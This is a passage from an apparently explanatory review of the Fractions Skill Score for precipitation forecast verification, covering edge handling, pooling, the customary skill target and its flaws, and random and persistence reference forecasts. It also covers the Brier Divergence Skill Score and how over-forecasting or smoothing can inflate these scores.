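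Percentile thresholds also need amounts to rank, so they don't work for events that either happen or don't. Even for rain, the same percentile can mean very different weather on different days. In Roberts's data, the wettest 25%, 10%, 5% and 1% of cells corresponded on average to more than 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.5 mm in an hour. None of these is heavy rain, and on a day with little rain the wettest 5% may be drizzle.

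### Windows that cross the edge of the map

A window centred near the edge extends beyond the map, where there are no data. The analyst can treat the missing cells as dry, fill them with a mirror image of the map, take data from a larger area, or leave out every cell whose window does not fit. Leaving cells out shrinks the compared area as the windows grow, so scores for different window sizes cover different regions.

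Treating the area outside the map as dry can bring back the bias that percentile thresholds are supposed to remove. With 3 × 3 windows, a rainy cell in the interior lies inside nine windows, one on an edge six, and one in a corner four. In the 5 × 5 example, both maps have 6 rainy cells, but more of the observed ones are at the edge. Adding up the rainy cells in all the windows gives 48 for the forecast and 43 for the observations, so the forecast appears to have 12% more rain. Filling the area outside with a mirror image of the map makes every cell count nine times, so the totals are equal. Antonio and Aitchison prove that this holds for any window size they consider, and use the mirror method for that reason.

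The treatment of the edges matters most when the windows or the displacements are large. Skok calculated that a nearby border can lower the score of a displaced rainy cell or raise it by at most a third. Skok and Roberts (2016), in *Analysis of Fractions Skill Score properties for random precipitation fields and ECMWF*, examined eight years of European forecasts with different edge treatments. They report that the edges do little harm if the region is large compared with the typical displacement, but do more if the two are similar in size. A study of a small country with windows hundreds of kilometres wide should therefore state how it handled the edges.

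### Combining many forecasts

Researchers usually want one score for a month or a year of forecasts. Averaging the daily scores causes problems on dry days. If neither map has an event, the formula gives 0/0 and the score is undefined. If only one map has an event, the score is 0, however small the event is.

Mittermaier (2021), in *A “meta” analysis of the Fractions Skill Score*, recommends adding up the numerators and denominators over all cases before dividing:

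$$\text{FSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k \text{FBS}_k}{\sum_k \text{FBS}_{\text{worst},k}}$$

where $k$ runs over the forecasts. Three invented days show the difference:

| Day | Squared differences | Worst possible | FSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread rain, well placed | 40 | 200 | 0.80 |
| Small shower forecast, none observed | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dry on both maps | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| All three pooled | 42 | 202 | 0.79 |

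The average of the two defined scores is 0.40, so one small false alarm halves the result. Leaving out the zero gives 0.80, but excluding zeros would also remove serious failures. Suppose the second day's forecast had predicted a large storm that never came, with 100 in both columns. The day's score would still be 0 and the average would still be 0.40, while the pooled score would fall to 1 − 140/300 = 0.53. Mittermaier (2018) warns in a conference abstract, *Understanding the characteristics of the Fractions Skill Score*, that excluding the zeros removes the forecasts that failed completely.

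*History for stat_analysis FSS* (Halley Gotway, 2020) records a help request about this problem from a user whose verification software returned no score for a whole series of days because one day had no events. In a pooled sum, such a day adds zero to both the numerator and the denominator, so it leaves the score unchanged and the forecast gets no credit for being correctly dry.

Pooling gives more weight to days with a lot of rain. Roberts says that pooling is the same as averaging when percentile thresholds are used. This is exactly true at grid scale, because every map has the same number of events. In wider windows, the sum of squares also depends on how closely the events cluster, so days with compact rain areas still get somewhat more weight.

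The same formula works for an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. The analyst averages the members' fractions in each window and uses the average as $f_j$. Singleton's *Ensemble Fractions Skill Score with harp* describes this calculation in software from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, and *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* uses it for a machine-learned model. An ensemble can score higher than its members when their forecasts are spread around the truth. If one member puts a narrow band $d$ cells too far east and another puts it $d$ cells too far west, each scores 0.50 in windows of width $2d$, but their average scores 0.67.

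### Forecasts at 12, 4 and 1 km

Roberts and Lean used the score to compare three versions of the Met Office's weather model, with grid spacings of 12, 4 and 1 km. They ran each version for 10 days with convection (rising warm air that produces showers and thunderstorms) in the summers of 2003 and 2004. All the forecasts started from the 12-km model's state, so that a finer version could not score better just because it started with better information.

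To decide when a forecast was good enough, they set a target halfway between the score of a random forecast at grid scale and a perfect score. The random forecast's expected score equals the base rate, so the target is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{base rate}}{2}$$

For the wettest 5% of cells, the threshold for useful skill is 0.525. A forecast that misplaces a narrow rain band by half the window's width scores close to this, although later researchers have disputed whether such a score shows useful skill.

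The 1-km model reached the target in windows about 40–70 km wide, some 10–20 km narrower than the 12-km model needed. If the windows are about twice as wide as the displacement, the 1-km model typically put rain 20–35 km out of place, 5–10 km closer than the 12-km model did. That error is still 20 to 35 times the model's grid spacing, so the model could not reliably place rain in individual 1-km cells.

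The 1-km model had the highest scores at all scales above about 10–15 km. A researcher comparing the models only cell by cell could have concluded that the finer grid brought no benefit. The gain was largest for heavy, localised rain, even though such rain is harder to predict.

Finer spacing did not always help, as the 4-km model was little better than the 12-km model. Roberts and Lean attribute this to the difficulty of representing convection with 4-km grid cells, which are too wide to simulate many individual storms properly. Starting from the coarse 12-km state made the problem worse, because the model first had to develop the missing detail.

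The sample covers only 10 days from two summers. The advantage of a finer grid may also depend on the weather. Lledó and colleagues compared experimental forecasts at 9 and 4.5 km for the cloud patterns of storm Ciara, which crossed western Europe in February 2020. In a region of cold air with many small clouds, the two forecasts scored similarly at grid scale, but the 4.5-km forecast scored better in wider windows. Along the storm's main front, the 9-km forecast scored better at every scale because the 4.5-km forecast made the front too wide. This was only one storm, but it shows that wider windows do not always favour the finer model.

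### A year of forecasts

Roberts then applied the score to a much larger set of forecasts, from the Met Office's operational 12-km model for the whole of 2003. The forecasts started twice a day, and he compared their hourly rain with radar over the first 24 hours. For each percentile threshold, he looked for the narrowest window in which the score reached the target, with an uncertainty of about 10 km:

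| Cells counted as events | Width in the first hour (km) | Width in the 24th hour (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Wettest 1% | 140 | 230 |
| Wettest 5% | 75 | 140 |
| Wettest 10% | 40 | 85 |
| Wettest 25% | 30 | 65 |

For the wettest 5%, the necessary width rose from 75 to 140 km in a day. It roughly doubled for the other thresholds too, although the ratios are uncertain. For the wettest 25%, errors of 10 km in both widths mean the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to nearly 4.

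The type of rain mattered at least as much as the lead time. Even in the first hour, the most localised rain needed windows 140 km wide, or about 12 grid lengths. Roberts concludes that the model seriously misplaced the local peaks from the start. Widespread rain needed windows less than half as wide, even after a full day. Part of this contrast comes from the score itself, because large rain areas overlap more easily than small ones displaced by the same distance.

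Roberts compared the curves with the score of a random forecast and with the target, but not with persistence, which here would be the last radar map before the forecast. The widths therefore show at what scales the model's rain pattern was close to the radar's, but not whether it was closer than that map, which could be hard to beat in the first hour.

Percentile thresholds force the score towards 1 at every lead time as the windows approach the size of the region. In windows 674 km wide, the score therefore had little room to fall, and it hardly fell over 24 hours. This does not by itself show that the model could predict large-scale rain patterns a day ahead almost as well as an hour ahead.

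For all but the wettest 1% of cells, forecasts lost the most skill over the first six hours in windows between 40 and 100 km wide, and much less at the 12-km grid scale. In those windows, half of the day's total loss of skill had occurred within six to eight hours. Weather services begin each forecast by adjusting a recent one to fit new observations, a step called data assimilation. Roberts reasoned that if the model's average skill stays the same through the year, this step must restore, on average, the skill that forecasts lose in their first hours. New observations therefore seem to have helped the model place rain areas to within several tens of kilometres, but did little to put rain in the right cell.

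## When does a fractions skill score show that a forecast has skill?

If rain falls at random on a tenth of the cells of a large map, and a forecast independently scatters the same amount of rain at random, the expected FSS is 0.10 for single cells, 0.50 in 3 × 3 windows, 0.74 in 5 × 5 windows and 0.90 in 9 × 9 windows. Wide windows all contain about the same share of rainy cells, so the fractions match even though the forecast has no information about where it will rain. A high FSS in a wide window is therefore evidence of skill only if it exceeds the score of a null model in the same window.

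### The customary target

Researchers usually compare the FSS with Roberts and Lean's target, $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{b}{2}$, where $b$ is the base rate, and call the forecast useful in the narrowest window that reaches the target and in all wider ones. In the example the target is 0.55, which two unrelated maps would reach with 5 × 5 windows.

Kumar, Sunil and PE still used the target in *Boundary-layer scheme selection outweighs microphysics in WRF simulations* (2026), where they tested twelve versions of a regional weather model on the rain that flooded Kerala in August 2018. More than 50 mm a day fell on 35.9% of the grid points, so the target was 0.679. Six versions scored between 0.80 and 0.83 at single grid points. Another version produced about 30% too much rain overall and had by far the largest errors in amount, but it reached the target in windows three points (about 83 km) wide.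 Kumar and colleagues explain that its heavy rain covered such a broad area that it was bound to overlap much of the observed heavy rain.

Sunil (2026), in *Sensitivity of 9 km WRF rainfall simulations to cumulus and microphysics schemes*, applied the target to nine simulations of heavy rain over the Western Himalaya in July 2023. The targets ranged from 0.573 for rain above 50 mm a day to 0.895 for rain above 1 mm a day. At the three highest thresholds, all nine simulations reached the target in windows three points wide, so meeting the target at this width did not separate good simulations from poor ones. The scores themselves were more informative, because at the 20 mm threshold in the same windows, simulations with one treatment of convection averaged 0.723 and those with another averaged 0.682.

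### Two forecasts in one formula

Roberts and Lean described the target as the grid-scale score of a uniform forecast, which gives every cell a fraction equal to the base rate. Antonio and Aitchison show that the formula does not match this description. They credit Gregor Skok with noticing the mismatch in 2015.

The uniform forecast is wrong by $1-b$ in the cells with rain and by $b$ in the others, so its average squared error is $b(1-b)^2 + (1-b)b^2 = b(1-b)$. This is the numerator. The denominator is the average squared forecast fraction plus the average squared observed fraction. For the observations, which are all 0 or 1, this average is $b$. For the uniform forecast it is $b^2$, but the target results only if one uses $b$ again:

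$$1 - \frac{b(1-b)}{b + b} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b}{2}$$

An average square of $b$ belongs to a forecast that puts rain in a random share $b$ of the cells. The numerator thus comes from a uniform forecast and the denominator from a random yes/no forecast. Using either forecast throughout gives a much lower score:

| Base rate | Customary target | Uniform forecast | Random yes/no forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
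| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.359 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

Antonio and Aitchison also point out that the two forms of the FSS always agree for a real forecast but disagree when the two forecasts are mixed in this way. The form with squared differences gives $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{b}{2}$, and the form with products gives $b$.

The target is the midpoint between a random and a perfect score, but using the midpoint is only a convention, and the random score used to calculate it applies only at grid scale. As the windows widen, the random forecast's score rises towards 1 while the target stays fixed.

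### What the target does measure

The main argument for the target is that it measures displacement, since a narrow rain band scores 0.5 in windows twice as wide as its position error. In their 2016 study of the score, Skok and Roberts analysed randomly placed rain and concluded that the criterion for a useful forecast is "a meaningful concept". They advise that a score above 0.5 is a good sign of a useful forecast in most situations.

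Skok and Roberts (2018), in *Estimating the displacement in precipitation forecasts using the Fractions Skill Score*, tested the link between the score and displacement on idealised and real cases. The estimated displacement was directly related to the true displacement, though large continuous rain areas influenced it much more than small ones. It also compared well with the average distance to the nearest rain area on the other map when the areas were similar in size. They recommend percentile thresholds unless the bias is known to be small, and an adjusted version of the estimate for rain areas that partly overlap. The estimate is less reliable when the forecast has far too many or too few events.

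Antonio and Aitchison accept in their preprint that the old target seems to work well for this purpose. They are more cautious in the published version, which cites a 2020 comparison of distance measures by Eric Gilleland and colleagues. In that comparison, the estimate often correlated well with displacement, but it was undefined for some maps with no events and depended on the position and orientation of the rain areas within the region.

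However, a forecast can place rain close to observed rain without having skill. In the example of random maps, one cell in ten has rain, so a forecast rainy cell is seldom more than two or three cells from an observed one. The unrelated maps pass the target in 5 × 5 windows because rain is common, and the estimated displacement is indeed small. Antonio and Aitchison make a related point about the 2016 analysis. For two random maps, the FSS reaches the reference value when the windows contain one rainy cell on average, and it is not clear why a forecast should become skilful at that point.

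The window width at which a forecast meets the target can therefore summarize its position error fairly well. Whether that error is small enough to show skill depends on how far out of place a simple forecast would have been.

### Means, variability and correlation

To find the score of a simple forecast at any scale, Antonio and Aitchison rewrite the FSS with ordinary statistics. Let $\bar f$ and $\bar o$ be the mean forecast and observed fractions, $s_f$ and $s_o$ their standard deviations (the typical distance from the mean), and $r$ the correlation between them. All of these refer to fractions in windows of one particular width. The average of $f_j o_j$ is $\bar f \bar o + r s_f s_o$, and the average of $f_j^2$ is $\bar f^2 + s_f^2$. Substituting these into the product form gives

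$$\text{FSS} = \frac{2\left(\bar f\,\bar o + r\,s_f s_o\right)}{\bar f^2 + \bar o^2 + s_f^2 + s_o^2}$$

If the researcher uses percentile thresholds and fills the area beyond the edges with a mirror image, both means equal the base rate. Suppose the two standard deviations are also equal, and let $C$ be the standard deviation divided by the mean. The formula then shortens to

$$\text{FSS} = \frac{1 + rC^2}{1 + C^2}$$

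Only $r$ depends on whether the forecast has the rain in the right places. $C$ depends on how much the rain fraction varies across the map, and it falls as the windows widen, because the fractions become more similar from window to window. When $C$ is small, the score is close to 1 whatever the correlation.

With $C = 0.5$, for instance, a forecast whose fractions are uncorrelated with the observed fractions scores 0.80. If the correlation is −0.5, with rain forecast mostly where it was dry, the score is 0.70. Even a correlation of −1 gives a score of 0.60, which is above the customary target of 0.55 for a base rate of 0.1.

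### A random forecast for every window width

Antonio and Aitchison propose replacing the target with the score of an actual random forecast, one that gives each cell rain with probability $b$, independently of every other cell. Its mean fraction is $b$ and its correlation with the observations is zero. Because the cells are independent, the variance of its fractions shrinks in proportion to the number of cells in the window. With windows $w$ cells wide, the expected score is close to

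$$\text{FSS}_{\text{random}} = \frac{2b^2}{2b^2 + \dfrac{b(1-b)}{w^2} + s_o^2}$$

The formula uses the observations' actual standard deviation $s_o$, which the researcher measures at each window width. Real rain falls in clusters, so its fractions vary more than those of a random map. Skok and Roberts had treated both maps as random to study the score mathematically. For single cells, $s_o^2$ is $b(1-b)$ and the formula gives $b$, the random score that Roberts and Lean had found. As the windows widen, the reference score rises towards 1. When Antonio and Aitchison scored randomly generated forecasts, the results were almost indistinguishable from the formula's values.

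A forecast can reach the target score while scoring little better than a random forecast. In the Himalayan study, 79% of the observations exceeded 1 mm a day, so the target was 0.895. By this formula, a random forecast would score at least about 0.87 in 3 × 3 windows, because averaging over windows cannot increase the variance of the observed fractions.

A forecast with some information about where the rain will fall can pass the customary target and still score lower than a random forecast. Suppose the base rate is 0.1 and the observed fractions in windows 15 cells wide have a standard deviation of 0.1. The random forecast scores 0.66. A forecast with realistic variability and a correlation of 0.2 with the observed fractions scores 0.60, which is above the target. It would need a correlation of about 0.32 to beat the random forecast.

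This happens because isolated random cells average out. In wide windows the random forecast has nearly the same fraction everywhere, which makes it almost identical to a forecast of the average. For a forecast that varies as much as the observations, the correlation needed to beat it is zero at grid scale and approximately

$$r > \frac{1}{2 + C^2}$$

in wide windows, which approaches one half as $C$ falls. Persistence needs the same correlation of one half to beat climatology on squared error, and for the same reason: a forecast with full variability pays for every departure it puts in the wrong place.

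A forecast can therefore score below the random reference even though it contains some information about position, because it varies too much for the amount of information it has. A score above the reference is a more reliable result, but at grid scale it requires only a correlation above zero.

### Four forecasts for East Africa

Antonio and Aitchison applied both references to four forecasts of six-hour rainfall over equatorial East Africa in 2019. The forecasts came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the observations from satellites, both on a 0.1-degree grid. The wettest 10% of cells counted as events, so the customary target was 0.55 in all four cases. Antonio and Aitchison chose these cases to illustrate unusual behaviour, so they do not show how often the two references disagree.

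On 1 March the forecast beat the random reference at every window width, but it did not reach the customary target until the windows were about 100 km wide. A researcher who relied on that target would have concluded that the forecast was not useful at finer scales. Earlier studies also found that forecasts below the target can have considerable skill.

On 15 March the forecast was better than random only in windows narrower than about 200 km. It reached the customary target at about 2,500 km (the Antonio and Aitchison preprint gives about 2,000 km), where its fractions had a strong negative correlation with the observed ones. The correlation was negative because the forecast put the rainiest area in a different part of the region from where it was observed, as maps of the fractions in windows 2,211 km wide show. By the customary reading, this forecast would be useful at about 2,500 km and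 above, where it was in fact no better than random.

On 16 March the score dropped below the random reference at about 1,000 km and rose above it again at about 3,500 km. On 31 May the forecast never beat the random reference, although it passed the usual target at about 1,500 km. The forecast's correlation with the observations improved as the windows widened, but its rain was much more concentrated than the observed rain, which cancelled out the improvement.

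Antonio and Aitchison conclude that a forecast can have skill over one or more ranges of scale. Widening the window can reduce skill if a forecast places storms well relative to one another within a district but puts too much of the total rain in the wrong half of the region. The wider window removes small position errors first, so the large error makes up most of what is left. The usual search for a single width above which a forecast is useful relies on the assumption that widening the window can only help.

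The evidence for skill above 3,500 km on 16 March is weak, though. The region is about 3,000 km across, so a window that wide extends beyond the map and relies on mirrored data. Nearly all fractions are then close to the base rate, and any difference between the forecast and the reference has little practical meaning. The loss of skill at 1,000 km is more informative because windows of that width still distinguish one part of the region from another.

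### Scoring the persistence map

Hardly anyone would use random scatter as a forecast, and Antonio and Aitchison suggest climatology and persistence as alternatives. For persistence, scoring the latest observed map directly is simpler and probably more accurate than using their formula, which would require the correlation between that map and the outcome.

The persistence map must have been available when the forecaster issued the forecast. If the forecast is of a six-hour total, the persistence map should be the latest complete six-hour total. The windows, edge treatment and method of pooling days should also be the same for the forecast and the persistence map. With percentile thresholds, the persistence map gets its own cut-off, as the forecast does.

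Suppose a forecast puts a narrow rain band 3 cells away from the observed one. The observed band has moved 12 cells since the last map, so persistence misplaces it by 12 cells. Each forecast's fractions skill score is $1 - d/w$ when the window width $w$ is greater than the displacement $d$, and 0 in narrower windows. The last row gives the ordinary skill score with persistence as the null model.

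| Window width (cells) | 3 | 7 | 15 | 25 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSS of the forecast | 0 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| FSS of persistence | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Skill relative to persistence | 0 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

As the window widens from 15 to 25 cells, the difference between the two scores falls from 0.60 to 0.36, but only because both scores approach 1. The forecast keeps its advantage, since its position error is still a quarter of persistence's and its skill score relative to persistence stays at 0.75.

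In windows of 25 cells, both the forecast and persistence meet the customary target, which is about one half for such a narrow band, so the target does not distinguish them. If the errors were swapped, with the forecast 12 cells out and persistence 3, the forecast would still meet the target with a score of 0.52, but its skill relative to persistence would be (0.52 − 0.88)/(1 − 0.88) = −3.

The same result holds more generally. If the forecast, the persistence map and the observations all have the same mean fraction and the same standard deviation, the skill score is

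$$\frac{\text{FSS}_{\text{forecast}} - \text{FSS}_{\text{persistence}}}{1 - \text{FSS}_{\text{persistence}}} = 1 - \frac{1 - r_{\text{forecast}}}{1 - r_{\text{persistence}}}$$

where each $r$ is a correlation with the observed fractions. $C$ cancels out, so the automatic rise of the FSS with window width no longer affects the result. Even when the means are equal, the standard deviations can differ if the model's rain is smoother or more clustered than real rain.

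The skill score relative to persistence becomes unreliable when persistence has an FSS close to 1. If persistence has an FSS of 0.990 and the forecast has 0.992, the skill score is 0.20, but a change of 0.002 in the forecast's FSS could erase or double it. Researchers should therefore report both FSS values as well as the skill score, and give little weight to windows where both values are nearly perfect.

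### A reference that does not depend on the forecast

Because the denominator of the FSS depends on the forecast's own fractions, it differs between forecasts of the same event. The Brier Divergence Skill Score (BDnSS) uses the same fractions but divides by the error of an outside reference:

$$\text{BDnSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (f_j - o_j)^2}{\sum_j (c_j - o_j)^2}$$

Here $c_j$ is the reference's fraction in the window around cell $j$. Stein and Stoop (2024) introduced the score for ensembles and for single forecasts in *Evaluation of probabilistic forecasts of binary events with the neighborhood brier divergence*. They pool the forecasts and the observations within each window, then calculate the squared difference between the two frequencies.

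Every forecast's BDnSS has the same denominator, so the forecast with the smallest squared error always has the highest BDnSS. Stein and Stoop (2023) point out in *Use of the neighborhood Brier Divergence for ensemble forecasts verification* that this is not true of the FSS. Widening the misplaced rain band from 1 to 9 cells raised its grid-scale FSS from 0 to 0.2, but it also quadrupled the squared error in each row from 2 to 8, which lowers the BDnSS for any fixed reference.

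The standard reference is the sample climatology, which is the average observed fraction over all the cells and times in the test. Its squared error is simply the variance of the observed fractions. Stein and Stoop use this to split the score into two parts:

$$\text{BDnSS} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability error}}{\text{variance of the observed fractions}}$$

The reliability error measures, for example, whether windows with a forecast fraction of 0.4 have an average observed fraction of 0.4. Resolution measures how well the forecast separates windows with much rain from those with little. Their version includes corrections for differences among forecasts in the same group. A low score can thus occur because the forecast fractions are systematically too high or because the forecast fails to distinguish wet areas from dry ones.

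The sample climatology is a pooled average, so it is a weak null model if the test covers places with different climates. A local average would be stricter.

To test against persistence, the researcher uses the fractions of the latest map as $c_j$. For the displaced bands, this gives the same values as before, including 0.75 in all windows at least 12 cells wide, because the forecast and persistence have the same FSS denominator. When the forecast and persistence differ in amount or variability, the BDnSS is easier to interpret because it is the share of persistence's squared error that the forecast removes.

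Météo-France used persistence in this way before the BDnSS was named. Amodei and Stein (2009), in *Deterministic and fuzzy verification methods for a hierarchy of numerical models*, converted forecasts of daily rain into fractions and calculated their squared-error skill relative to persistence. Stein, Amodei and colleagues, in *Verification of the operational high-resolution model AROME*, applied the method to the French 2.8-km model throughout 2010 and found that skill relative to persistence increased with window size. The displaced bands show one way this can happen, because widening the window reduces only the forecast's relative error until the window is wider than persistence's displacement error.

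Météo-France then fixed the window at a radius of 50 km because some of its forecasts are for French administrative areas, which are about that size. Choosing a window to suit the forecast's use is safer than choosing the one with the highest skill score. In the widest windows, a forecast may also beat its reference for reasons unrelated to position. Amodei, Sanchez and Stein show in *Deterministic and fuzzy verification of the cloudiness of High Resolution operational models* that when the window covers the whole region, the only remaining error is in the number of events. Land-change modellers reach the same limit when they merge a map into a single block.

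Comparing a model with persistence also helps separate changes in the model from changes in the weather. Amodei, Sanchez and Stein (2015), in *Verification of the French operational high-resolution model AROME*, report that dividing the model's scores by those of persistence removed most of the year-to-year variation. A year of slow-moving weather is easier to forecast with either the model or persistence, so the model's raw score could improve even if the model did not.

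### When a worse forecast scores higher

Choosing the right null model does not help if forecasters can raise the score by forecasting too many events or smoothing the fractions. To calculate how much each can add, Antonio describes a forecast by two ratios. Let $m$ be its mean fraction divided by the observed mean, and $q$ its standard deviation divided by the observed one. Both are 1 for a forecast with the right number of events and realistic variability. $C$ is again the observed standard deviation divided by the observed mean. The scores are then

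$$\text{FSS} = \frac{2\left(m + qrC^2\right)}{1 + m^2 + C^2(1 + q^2)}$$

$$\text{BDnSS} = 1 - \frac{(m-1)^2 + C^2\left(1 + q^2 - 2rq\right)}{B}$$

where $B$ is the squared error of the reference, divided by the square of the observed mean. Antonio changes one ratio at a time, holds everything else fixed, and looks for the value that gives the highest score. A sound measure would be highest at 1.

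For the number of events, the BDnSS passes this test because $(m-1)^2$ is smallest when $m$ is 1. The FSS is highest at

$$m = \sqrt{1 + C^2(1 + q^2) + q^2C^4r^2} - qC^2r$$

This is never below 1, so too many events can raise the score but too few cannot.

For smoothing, both scores fail. The BDnSS is highest when $q$ equals $r$ (or zero, if $r$ is negative), just as damped persistence has the lowest squared error when it keeps a share $r$ of each departure. With the right number of events, the FSS is highest at

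$$q = \frac{\sqrt{1 + C^2r^2(2 + C^2)} - 1}{C^2r}$$

for positive correlations. In narrow windows, where $C$ is large, this is close to 1, so smoothing gains almost nothing. In wide windows it approaches $r$, the same as for the BDnSS.

These formulas give the following values for $C = 1$. The BDnSS column uses Antonio's reference forecast, which is unrelated to the observations but varies as much as they do.

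| Correlation $r$ | FSS with $m = q = 1$ | Best $m$ for the FSS | Gain in FSS | Best $q$ for the FSS | Gain in FSS | Gain in BDnSS at $q = r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.003 | 0.89 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 0.018 | 0.65 | 0.024 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.048 | 0.29 | 0.086 | 0.32 |

The effects are small for a good forecast: at a correlation of 0.8, forecasting 11% too many events adds only 0.003 to the FSS. They matter most for poor forecasts, where researchers are most likely to disagree about whether there is any skill. The FSS of two models can easily differ by less than 0.05, and Antonio finds that forecasting too many events can add more than that when the correlation is below about 0.5, and much more when it is negative.

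Smoothing raises the BDnSS several times as much as it raises the FSS, partly because the two scores have different scales. When $C$ is 1, an increase of 0.1 in the correlation adds 0.05 to the FSS and 0.1 to the BDnSS. At a correlation of 0.5, smoothing is therefore equivalent to raising the correlation by about 0.05 for the FSS and about 0.13 for the BDnSS. On this measure, the FSS is still less sensitive to smoothing, but by a factor of two or three instead of five.

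The gain in BDnSS from smoothing also depends on the reference. With Stein and Stoop's sample climatology, the reference error is half as large, so the gain doubles to 0.25 at a correlation of 0.5. An unsmoothed forecast with that correlation has a BDnSS of zero against climatology, so smoothing alone could make a forecast with no apparent skill seem to have some.

The same problem affects tests against persistence. Suppose the fractions on the latest map have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and $C$ is 1. Halving every fraction's distance from the mean produces just damped persistence, but this has a BDnSS of 0.25 relative to the original map. The FSS rises from 0.75 to 0.77, which closes only 8% of the gap to a perfect score. A neural network trained to minimise squared error may smooth its forecasts similarly, so a modest BDnSS against persistence could come entirely from smoothing.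 Reporting $r$ and $q$ for both the model and persistence would show whether it does.

Antonio prefers the BDnSS for yes/no events such as floods, where percentile thresholds cannot correct the number of events. The BDnSS counts errors in amount correctly but can give a smooth forecast a large advantage. The FSS with percentile thresholds is less vulnerable to smoothing, but it ignores errors in amount.

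The analysis varies the mean, the standard deviation and the correlation independently, although in a real forecast they usually change together. Widening every rain area, for example, changes all three. Some combinations are impossible, and for certain negative correlations the formula gives an FSS below zero. The three statistics also don't fully describe the fractions, since two sets can share them but differ in their extremes. The gains therefore show how the scores respond in principle, not how much real forecasters have gained. Measuring that would require smoothing or inflating real forecasts and scoring them again.

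Some measures avoid both problems by giving each kind of error its own term. One that Antonio considers promising is the symmetric bounded efficiency:

$$1 - \sqrt{(r-1)^2 + \left(\frac{\bar o - \bar f}{\bar o + \bar f}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{s_o - s_f}{s_o + s_f}\right)^2}$$

If the other terms stay fixed, any error in the mean or the standard deviation lowers this score, so neither extra events nor smoothing can raise it. However, it is harder to interpret than a share of squared error, and researchers have barely explored such measures for weather forecasts.

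## What else can separate large-scale skill from small-scale error?

Widening the window raises the FSS even of a forecast that contains no information. Averaging can also raise the correlation between a forecast and the outcome, which is more useful. It does this for persistence too, so a forecast that scores better on a coarser map has not necessarily improved relative to its null model.

### Why averaging changes skill

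Suppose each cell's departure from its average is the sum of two independent parts, each with variance 1. The first is a large-scale part that neighbouring cells share, with a correlation of 0.9 between the latest map and the forecast date. The second is local noise that is independent from cell to cell, with a correlation of 0.1 between the same dates. For a single cell, the correlation is (0.9 + 0.1)/(1 + 1) = 0.50.

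Averaging over $n$ cells leaves the shared part as it is but divides the variance of the noise by $n$. The correlation of the averaged field is therefore

$$r_n = \frac{0.9 + 0.1/n}{1 + 1/n}$$

With 16 cells, $r$ is 0.85. The error of persistence is $2(1-r)$ times that of climatology, so this ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.29.

The example also includes a model that predicts the large-scale part slightly better than persistence, with a correlation of 0.95. Its small-scale detail has realistic variance but no relation to the real detail.

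| Cells averaged | Correlation of persistence | Error of persistence (climatology = 1) | Error of the model (climatology = 1) | Model's skill relative to persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.42 |

The model does worse than persistence at grid scale but better on coarser maps, because averaging removes the small-scale variation that it predicts badly. With climatology as the null model, the model's skill score for 16 cells is 0.79, but persistence also scores 0.71.

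Averaging 16 cells would instead lower the correlation from 0.50 to 0.15 if the local part were the persistent one, with the two correlations swapped. Averaging also removes less noise if the noise in neighbouring cells is correlated.

Li and Stechmann (2018), in *Spatial and Temporal Averaging Windows and Their Impact on Forecasting*, found that spatial averaging improves forecasts in a simplified, exactly solvable model of tropical moisture. Moisture in the model spreads to neighbouring places while random disturbances add new detail, so broad patterns last longer than narrow ones. With their settings, the decay time is about 70 hours for a wave 10,000 km long but only about 2.5 hours for one 1,000 km long. The best forecast is damped persistence, with each wave damped at its own rate.

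They also divide the squared error by the variance of the averaged field. Averaging shrinks the variance, so the raw error can fall without any gain in skill. In the example above, even climatology's error falls from 2 to 1.06 when 16 cells are averaged.

In real forecasts, the benefit of averaging depends on what is being predicted. Li and Stechmann (2022), in *Systematic Assessment of the Effects of Space Averaging and Time Averaging*, used forecasts from the main US global weather model. At Madison, Wisconsin, widening the averaging area from 100 km to 900 km improved rain forecasts much more than lengthening the averaging period from one day to two, while the two changes helped temperature forecasts about equally. They centred each averaging period on the target time, because a period that starts at the target time extends further into the future, which makes the forecast harder. They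 also warn of "false skill" over very large areas, which contain so many weather systems that it is hard to tell where the skill comes from.

### What counts as a good forecast?

Averaging rainfall over an area tests whether the total is right. This suits a reservoir manager, since rain in the wrong part of the catchment still reaches the reservoir. Someone who issues flood warnings for a town may need a different test.

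Ebert brings several tests into one framework. All of them use a moving window, but they differ in what they take from it and in their definition of a good forecast:

| Method | Observations used | A forecast is good if |
|---|---|---|
| Upscaling | Average in the window | It has the same average |
| Fractions skill score | Fraction of the window with an event | It has the same fraction |
| Multi-event contingency table | Central cell only | It has at least one event close to an observed event |
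| Conditional square root of the ranked probability score (CSRR) | Central cell only | Its values in the window make the observed value likely |

The earlier 5 × 5 example, where the forecast missed the rain in the central cell, shows how much the definition matters. In the 3 × 3 window, the FSS compares a forecast fraction of 4/9 with an observed fraction of 3/9, a squared difference of only 0.01. The multi-event table records a hit because the forecast has rain somewhere in the window. The CSRR treats the forecast as a 4/9 chance of rain at a place where it did rain, so with a single threshold the squared error is (1 − 4/9)² = 0.31.

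Ebert calls the first two methods model-oriented because they evaluate the forecast only at scales the model can represent. The other two are user-oriented because they test the information a forecast gives someone at a particular place. They are stricter than the first two but more lenient than cell-by-cell matching.

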